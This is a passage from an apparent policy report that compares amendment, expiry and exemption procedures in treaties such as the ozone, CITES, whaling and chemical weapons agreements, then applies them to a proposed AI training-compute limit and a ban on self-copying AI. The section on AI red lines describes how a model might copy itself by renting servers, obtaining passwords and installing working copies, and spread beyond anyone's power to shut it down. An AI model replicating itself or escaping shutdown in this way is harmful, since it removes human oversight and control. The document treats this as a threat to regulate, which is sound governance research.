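These times apply only if nobody objects, and they exclude the wait for the next conference. Changes take effect after 90 days under the whaling commission and CITES, whose members can opt out, and after about six months under the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, whose members cannot. The extra three months matter little beside the delays that can come before a formal proposal. For example, no government proposed listing Novichoks in the chemical weapons treaty's first 21 years. Snapback was the fastest procedure because one state could start it and no other had to agree.

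### Binding governments that voted no

The two treaties that bind outvoted governments also restrict what the majority can impose on them. Under the ozone treaty, the majority can tighten limits only on chemicals already covered, and changes to the chemical weapons schedules mainly affect what states must declare and let inspectors see.

Procedures that let a majority bind every party are rare. *Treaty Amendment Procedures* classifies 491 procedures from 335 environmental agreements. Just over half give every party a veto over adopting a change. Another 39 per cent let a majority adopt it but allow each government to opt out, and only 6 per cent let a majority bind every party that stays in the treaty. By 2015, governments had amended agreements that combined majority voting with an opt-out 2.75 times on average, compared with 1.40 times for those with majority voting and no opt-out, and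 less than once for those that gave every party a veto. The opt-out may not explain the whole difference, because these agreements also tend to have more members, and nearly half of the procedures apply only to annexes.

*Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) examines what happens when governments give up the requirement of consent, through majority amendments, orders from bodies such as the UN Security Council, or court rulings that stretch a treaty's meaning. Requiring every state's consent leaves some of the states causing the problem outside the rules. Binding them without it extends the duty to more states, but more may ignore it because no world police force can make them comply.

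In an extreme example, the Security Council ordered all UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It copied the main provisions from a treaty that only four states had ratified. Helfer argues that imposing rules this way can work against terrorism, where governments gain from complying if others do too. It is harder with the environment, where each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. The ozone treaty reduced that temptation through trade restrictions and the Multilateral Fund.

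One defence of binding votes is that a state accepted the procedure when it joined. Helfer replies that the state can still refuse to comply later, and has more reason to refuse if it never accepted the duty itself. Russia and China similarly rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, under a procedure they had voted for ten years earlier.

### How typical are these treaties?

Seven sets of cases are too few to establish general rules, and they are not a random selection. Treaties tend to become well known through a striking success or a public quarrel, so agreements that governments update quietly are missing from these cases.

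The outcomes also had causes other than the procedures. Substitutes for CFCs were becoming available when the ozone treaty's members brought forward the phase-out. Inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can check for biological weapons. Hostility between Washington and Moscow would probably have damaged New START even with a different expiry clause. Comparisons within one treaty are more reliable, because they hold many of these conditions constant. For example, the same governments kept the krill ceiling but lost the area shares under the same consensus rule.

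The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series rather than picking cases by hand. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security, and date from 1925 to 2004 (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). One team of coders judged what problems the states had faced, and another recorded which clauses the states chose, so that a coder's view of the problem could not influence how the clauses were recorded.

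Most of these agreements have an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book on the sample, puts the share at over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. The chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* reports that 70 per cent let a party withdraw and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which excuses a party from some of its duties in difficult circumstances. Only 13 of the 234 have none of these three features. By this standard, the permanent treaties in the table are less usual than New START, which had a limited life.

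Koremenos attributes end dates to uncertainty. About 60 per cent of the agreements dealt with a problem whose future costs and benefits were hard to predict, and states were more likely to set an end date in these cases. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. An end date let them agree for a few years and then bargain again, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent over that period.

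The krill shares, like the coffee agreements, were renewed several times before they lapsed. But coffee exporters all had something to lose if the quota system ended, while some krill fleets could catch more without the area limits. End dates seem to work best when every government whose consent is needed would rather renew the agreement than let it lapse.

End dates may also help governments reach an agreement sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements with an end date and other short-term agreements. But these studies cover only agreements that governments concluded, so they reveal little about proposals that failed. Counting clauses also does not show whether an agreement solved its problem.

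Withdrawal clauses involve a similar compromise. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares them to insurance, because governments will join more readily and promise more if they can leave when an agreement turns out badly. But an easy exit tempts them to leave when a duty becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this have less reason to invest in complying. Most clauses that require notice set a period of six or twelve months, and the large majority do not require a government to give reasons.

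Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, argue that exit terms in investment treaties depend on uncertainty at home as well as doubts about the other country. A government may want an easy exit for itself but a difficult one for its partner. Their evidence from more than 2,500 treaties suggests that capital-exporting countries demand longer commitments from autocratic partners.

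### Do broad purposes last longer than lists?

The weapons treaties mostly fit this pattern. The biological weapons ban has covered new techniques since 1975 without an amendment. The chemical weapons treaty has a broad ban and specific lists. The ban already covered the poisons used in Salisbury in 2018 and against Navalny in 2020, though neither was on the lists when it was used. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's general wording on nuclear equipment has also lasted, while supplier countries have repeatedly updated their own lists.

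The whaling convention is an exception. Its stated purpose includes developing the whaling industry, which many members no longer support, but its specific catch limit of zero has lasted for four decades. The ozone treaty is another exception, because its members have kept its detailed list of limits useful by updating it. A list can last if governments maintain it, or if too few of them agree to remove an entry.

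A broad rule may also last because it requires little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's duty to negotiate on disarmament in good faith has survived since 1970, partly because it is hard to prove that a government has broken it. Koremenos notes that the United States has joined many permanent human rights treaties that are vague enough to require little change in its behaviour. The temporary coffee agreements, with their exact quotas, arguably required more of the country.

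### Does deadlock favour the default?

Legally, this is true almost by definition. The cases also show that governments content with the default have less reason to compromise, so their preferences can prolong the deadlock. The whaling moratorium, the krill shares and the UN arms embargo on Iran all fit this pattern, although the default kept the restriction for whaling and ended it for the other two. The non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties also fit, since their bans remain in force after every failed conference.

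A default that both sides dislike can instead encourage agreement. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021 because both governments then preferred the treaty to having no limits. Under the ozone treaty, the possibility of a vote may also have encouraged compromise.

CITES supports the pattern less strongly. The relaxations that failed in recorded votes in Samarkand lacked majority support, so the default did not keep in place rules that a majority wanted to change.

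A default also works only if governments accept it, and most did not when the United States tried to use snapback in 2020. It is weaker where governments can legally avoid it, as the three countries that hunt whales commercially have done.

### When does a review produce a decision?

The whaling commission's 1990 review is the clearest example of a body being required to hold a review but not to reach a decision. The biological weapons and non-proliferation treaties have similar review provisions, and their conferences can end without any agreement on substance.

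The Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension conference was different because members had to decide how long the treaty would last, and they did so in less than four weeks. The whaling commission's newer review of Indigenous hunting also leads to a definite outcome.

The ozone treaty shows that members can keep a treaty current without a duty to decide on changes. They only have to assess its controls, but they have repeatedly tightened them, helped by a workable voting rule and available substitutes for the controlled chemicals.

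Regular meetings of governments seem to help keep treaties current. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) covers 371 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015, 62 per cent of which had never been formally changed. Its main analysis found no statistically significant effect of regular meetings, but a few very frequently amended treaties may have distorted that analysis. In a separate analysis of amendments, treaties with regular meetings were amended at 4.6 times the rate of those without. For protocols, which are additional agreements attached to a treaty, the rate was 3.4 times as high. Governments that expect to update a treaty may also be more likely to set up regular meetings.

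### When does scientific advice change a rule?

The ozone treaty best fits the idea that expert advice needs a procedure for acting on it. Its experts report to governments that can change the treaty's limits by vote, and their findings about substitutes have helped to set phase-out dates. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Scientific Advisory Board can recommend additions to the schedules, but only a government can formally propose them. The biological weapons treaty has no permanent science body, and its members have used conference declarations to confirm that the ban covers new techniques.

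A procedure alone is not enough to keep a treaty current. Members of the whaling commission, CITES and the krill commission can all act on scientific advice, but those with other reasons to refuse a change have sometimes been numerous enough to block it.

Laurens and colleagues likewise found no discernible effect from committees and other arrangements for hearing outsiders. This is only indirect evidence about scientific advice, because their measure combines scientific committees with public participation. The study also counts only formal changes to a treaty, so it misses decisions in which members change their practice without amending the text. The researchers suggest that some arrangements may be badly designed or unused, or that governments' interests outweigh the advice.

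They found a stronger link between the rate at which treaties changed and the share of signatories that had not ratified them. In their model with control variables, a treaty that a tenth of its signatories had not ratified changed at a rate about 40 per cent higher than one that all of them had ratified. Governments may also change a treaty to attract important countries that have not joined. China and India at first refused to join the ozone treaty because it offered developing countries too little help, and the Multilateral Fund probably helped to bring them in.

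## Testing the mechanisms on an AI red line

The older treaties regulate things that mostly change slowly, such as chemicals, catches and missiles. Two sample red lines help show how the same procedures would work for AI. The first bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the limit in both superintelligence drafts. The second bans deploying AI systems that can copy themselves without authorisation, for example by breaking into another company's servers and starting a copy there.

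### Purpose and measure

Each red line has a purpose and a technical measure. The compute limit is meant to stop anyone from building AI that people cannot control, and it uses the number of operations as a stand-in for that danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The second red line is meant to keep AI from spreading beyond anyone's power to shut it down. To measure that risk, testers would give a model tasks such as renting a server, getting hold of a password and installing a working copy of itself. The treaty would set how many of these tasks a model may complete before the ban applies.

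The measures should be much easier to change than the purposes. If the purpose is binding, as in the chemical weapons treaty, an outdated measure leaves a gap in inspection, but the treaty still prohibits what the measure misses. A company that deployed a self-copying system would break the AI treaty even if the system spread in a way that the official test did not cover. A binding purpose works less well for the compute limit, because a developer may not know that a model is dangerous until it has been trained.

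The chemical weapons treaty suggests that regular revision need not weaken a ban's stigma. Its members changed the schedules in 2020, and nobody took this as a sign that nerve agents were becoming acceptable. Some supporters of a ban may fear that people will take it less seriously if governments keep renegotiating it, and this worry is more serious if governments can reopen the ban's purpose. Governments could also weaken the purpose indirectly by adopting a test that almost every model passes, so an AI treaty should require evidence that any new measure still serves the purpose.

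### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms and training data improve. One year after the treaty starts, a developer who trains at the limit could build a model that would originally have needed three times as much computing, so the limit is in effect three times looser. After *t* years it is 3^*t* times looser.

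Threefold is probably too low. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the existing estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate was between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how many times looser a fixed limit becomes at each rate.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | After 90 days | After 1 year | After 2½ years | After 5 years |
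|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.2 | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| Threefold | 1.3 | 3 | 16 | 243 |
| Tenfold | 1.8 | 10 | 316 | 100,000 |
| Fiftyfold | 2.6 | 50 | about 17,700 | about 310 million |

The choice of rate matters little over 90 days but enormously over five years. The largest figures are extrapolations, too speculative to take literally, but the loosening is real. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. It used as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did much better on a broad test of knowledge.

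Other estimates fall within Ho's range and beyond it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a rate of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about six times a year, or nine for the models with the best algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest training run to reach each level of capability, the relevant measure for a government worried about imitators. However, its result depends partly on weights that the author chose by judgement.

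Patel and Han (2026) give an estimate at the low end in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had reduced the computing needed 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold, or about 44-fold together. That is slightly less than twofold a year over six years. They studied only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

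The limit might slow its own loosening. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and both save more computing in larger training runs. If nobody may train larger models, these savings should stop growing.

AI's contribution to research has the opposite effect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. If this doubling applied fully to efficiency, a tenfold yearly gain would become a hundredfold one.

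Negotiators could write a schedule of automatic cuts into the treaty, as the ozone treaty did for CFCs, but they would have to guess how fast the computing needed would fall. If they cut the limit threefold a year and the computing needed fell tenfold a year, the limit would be about 11 times too loose after two years. If they cut it tenfold a year and the computing needed fell only twofold, the limit would be 25 times too strict after two years. A schedule is still useful as a default that applies unless the parties adopt a better limit.

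Lowering the limit also stops working at some point. To keep a limit of 10^24 as strict as it was at first, the parties would have to reduce it to 10^22 after about four years at the threefold rate, or two years at the tenfold rate. The superintelligence drafts leave 16 chips unmonitored, and those chips can do that much training in about a week. *The Closing Window* concludes that if progress continues, limits on computing will eventually become infeasible, for instance once a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

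### Changing the yardstick

The parties may need to replace the unit as well as the number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

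Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which a count of operations misses. But it covers only pretraining, and much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure closely related to perplexity, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

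A perplexity limit would therefore loosen too. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that the capability of downloadable reasoning models at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into the later stages of training.

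The test for self-copying would also need updating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tests of self-copying could have a similar problem as models become too capable for the tasks.

Whatever measure they used, experts would get much of their evidence from the companies they were judging. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that AI labs rarely share data on pretraining loss. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's.

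OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses these figures to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. However, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the loss curve might be an artefact of the measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but outsiders can't settle the question without the code.

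The best reply to this objection comes from whaling, where scientists designed catch limits that shrink to zero if no new surveys are done. An AI treaty could likewise make permission to train or deploy a model depend on giving inspectors the evidence. This would only partly answer the objection, because companies would still know more than the inspectors and a secret government project would report nothing.

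### Six procedures compared

The table shows six procedures applied to both red lines, on the assumption that the review conference decides by consensus and that the expiring ban can be renewed only with every major power's consent.

| Procedure | If danger arrives early | If the fear proves exaggerated | If a major power blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-yearly review | The conference can declare that the self-copying ban covers a new method, but a lower compute limit needs an amendment | The ban stays until everyone agrees to relax it | The text stays the same |
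| Montreal-type adjustment | A lower limit or stricter test binds every party after about a year | The same majority can relax either measure | The others can outvote it, but it can leave |
| 90-day non-objection rule | A change can take effect in about three months | A relaxation is equally quick | Its objection stops the change or sends it to a vote |
| CITES-type stepwise relaxation | Two thirds can tighten the rule on incomplete evidence | Relaxing takes years, with monitoring after the first step | It can exempt itself from a stricter rule |
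| Expiring ban | The ban may lapse while the danger is growing | The ban ends without a vote | The ban lapses |
| Standing ban with expiring exemptions | Exemptions run out without a vote | Useful projects can get exemptions | The ban stays, but approval of exemptions may stall |

### Waiting five years

If reviews happen every five years, a problem discovered at a random time waits two and a half years, on average, for the next one. At the tenfold annual rate, a fixed compute limit would become about 316 times looser during that wait. Governments would still have to ratify a new limit after the review.

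If the conference fails, the legal text of both red lines stays the same, but over time the compute limit allows increasingly capable models while the self-copying ban covers more systems. The ban expands because models that are better at ordinary computer work will often be better at copying themselves too. A government that wants faster AI development could therefore block any change to the compute limit and wait for it to loosen. The same government would have to negotiate on self-copying, since deadlock would keep a growing share of its companies' products off the market unless developers found a way to remove the ability.

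### Outvoting a major power

A Montreal-type adjustment is faster, but the parties would still have to set the limit for conditions they expect later. An adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect. If the parties meet annually, the new limit must last another year before it is replaced, by which time the evidence behind it is two years old. At the tenfold rate, they would have to set the limit 100 times lower than the evidence required on the day of the proposal. Industry would correctly object that such a limit was far too strict when it took effect.

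The voting rule would be even harder to agree on. If a change needed support from countries with half the capacity of the leading AI supercomputers, a rule much like the ozone treaty's original one on consumption, the United States would have a veto because it has about three quarters of that capacity. Under the ozone treaty's later double-majority rule, other countries could outvote the United States, so it would probably refuse to join.

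If negotiators offered an opt-out instead, the countries most likely to use it would be the ones that matter most. An AI treaty whose limits did not bind the United States or China would leave out most of the activity it was meant to control. The usual remedy is to forbid opt-outs and penalize leaving, as the ozone treaty does with its trade rules. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so their host countries could refuse to supply a state outside the treaty. This could work against most countries, but it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the United States, and China is building its own supply. Whatever its procedures, the treaty would still depend on the continued consent of these two powers.

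A 90-day non-objection rule has the same difficulty. If one objection blocks a change, the United States or China can stop it. If an objection only sends the change to a vote, as under the chemical weapons treaty, the process can take much longer than 90 days. The joint Novichok proposal took 600 days in all. In that time, a compute limit would become six times looser at the threefold rate and 44 times looser at the tenfold rate. The rule is better suited to changes that nobody opposes, such as adding a newly discovered method of self-copying to the official test.

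### When the fear proves exaggerated

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, published the full model that November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. A research agenda from the campaign for AI red lines concedes that banning models at the level of GPT-3, GPT-2's 2020 successor, would probably have been a mistake, but considers the caution over GPT-2 very reasonable given what people knew at the time.

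Suppose governments had shared OpenAI's worry and banned training runs above 10^22 FLOP in 2019. The ban would have blocked GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23. A review conference held every five years would have first met in 2024 and might have failed. An adjustment procedure could have raised the limit within about a year of a proposal. Under stepwise relaxation, governments might first have allowed larger models under licence and watched what people did with them, much as OpenAI did over nine months. Monitoring for as long as CITES does would have taken four to six years.

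Such a delay would have mattered less than it seems, because at the threefold rate developers could have matched GPT-3 without exceeding the limit by about 2023. Better methods effectively loosen a fixed compute limit over time. This partly corrects a limit that is too strict but worsens one that is too loose, so it makes sense to let the parties tighten the limit more easily than they relax it. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose on research into more efficient methods would weaken this correction.

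The self-copying ban has no such correction. If good defences made self-copying harmless, or if the test was simply too sensitive, useful systems would stay banned until the parties acted. But relaxing the ban too far would be a worse mistake. *The Closing Window* rates the release of autonomous AI models as "almost impossible" to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a small cluster can run it, and the largest openly available models need only about a terabyte of storage. Governments could return an elephant population to Appendix I after a failed relaxation, but they could not recall every copy of a model. The first step of any relaxation should therefore keep the models inside monitored facilities.

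A rule that tightens easily and relaxes slowly may deter governments from signing. CITES works this way and has 185 members, but it rarely threatens a country's most important industries. Clear conditions for relaxing the ban would help. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a field of research with years of success in solving AI control problems, agreement that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Opponents of relaxing the ban could dispute almost any of these, as opponents of relaxing controls on the peregrine falcon disputed the data. Clear conditions would therefore only partly reassure governments, which would probably also want a date by which the parties had to vote on whether the conditions had been met.

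### A ban that ends, or exemptions that end

Of these mechanisms, an expiring ban works best if fears turn out to be exaggerated. But if the danger arrives earlier than expected, an end date does nothing to tighten the rule. An end date also weakens a ban's stigma more than changing a numerical limit does, because companies can treat the prohibited activity as something they will be allowed to do later.

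There is nevertheless a security argument for a short term. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the country that is behind starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, it needs only 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

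Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would therefore be quick enough at first but too slow a year later. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a breach takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than either country gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the second country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months.

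These results depend on assumed costs and benefits, which Gan calls illustrative. In the model, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, even if its rival overtakes it during the pause, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The dates are less reliable than the general point that a long ban needs inspections that become faster over time, while a short one can end before a cheat has caught up. Governments could tighten the inspections at each renewal, but they would also risk losing the ban.

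A standing ban with expiring exemptions avoids that risk. A medical project could request permission to exceed 10^24 FLOP for one training run. A security company could request an exemption for an AI system that copies itself across a customer's network to repair infected machines. It would need one because a system with that ability might also spread without permission. Each applicant would have to show why a safer method would not work, as farmers had to do for methyl bromide. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body approve exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but they set no end date for these exceptions.

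For AI, the exemption must cover use as well as training. A farmer whose methyl bromide exemption ends can't buy any more of the gas, but a company whose training permit ends still has the model. If permission to run the model also expires, the company has to return each year with new evidence. Inspectors would have to keep the model in a monitored facility throughout, because they could not verify that the company had deleted every copy.

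A major power could still block other countries' exemptions or demand generous ones for itself. Deciding exemptions by majority vote would reduce the blocking. The demands are harder to deal with, because governments might approve a bad exemption to keep the United States or China in the treaty. But each exemption would be public and temporary, and its supporters would have to defend it again a year later.

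### Is any treaty fast enough?

Even a good procedure may be too slow. Governments often take more than a year to ratify a treaty, and nobody can propose changing it until they do. All the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues' group expect that AI will probably become able in 2027 to replace a company's human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

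Emergency powers like those in both superintelligence drafts could help with the compute limit. The limit could also start well below the level experts consider dangerous. Neither remedy would help much against a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold in one step.

Slow decisions are much less of a problem for a rule that requires permission first. If a company must pass a test before deploying a system, the protection stays in place while officials take their time. The objection about speed is therefore strong against a fixed numerical limit that governments must keep voting to lower, but weaker against a ban whose exceptions need approval. It would be just as strong against the ban if governments waived the test to keep up with a rival, or if a system escaped from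 the developer before anyone had tested it.
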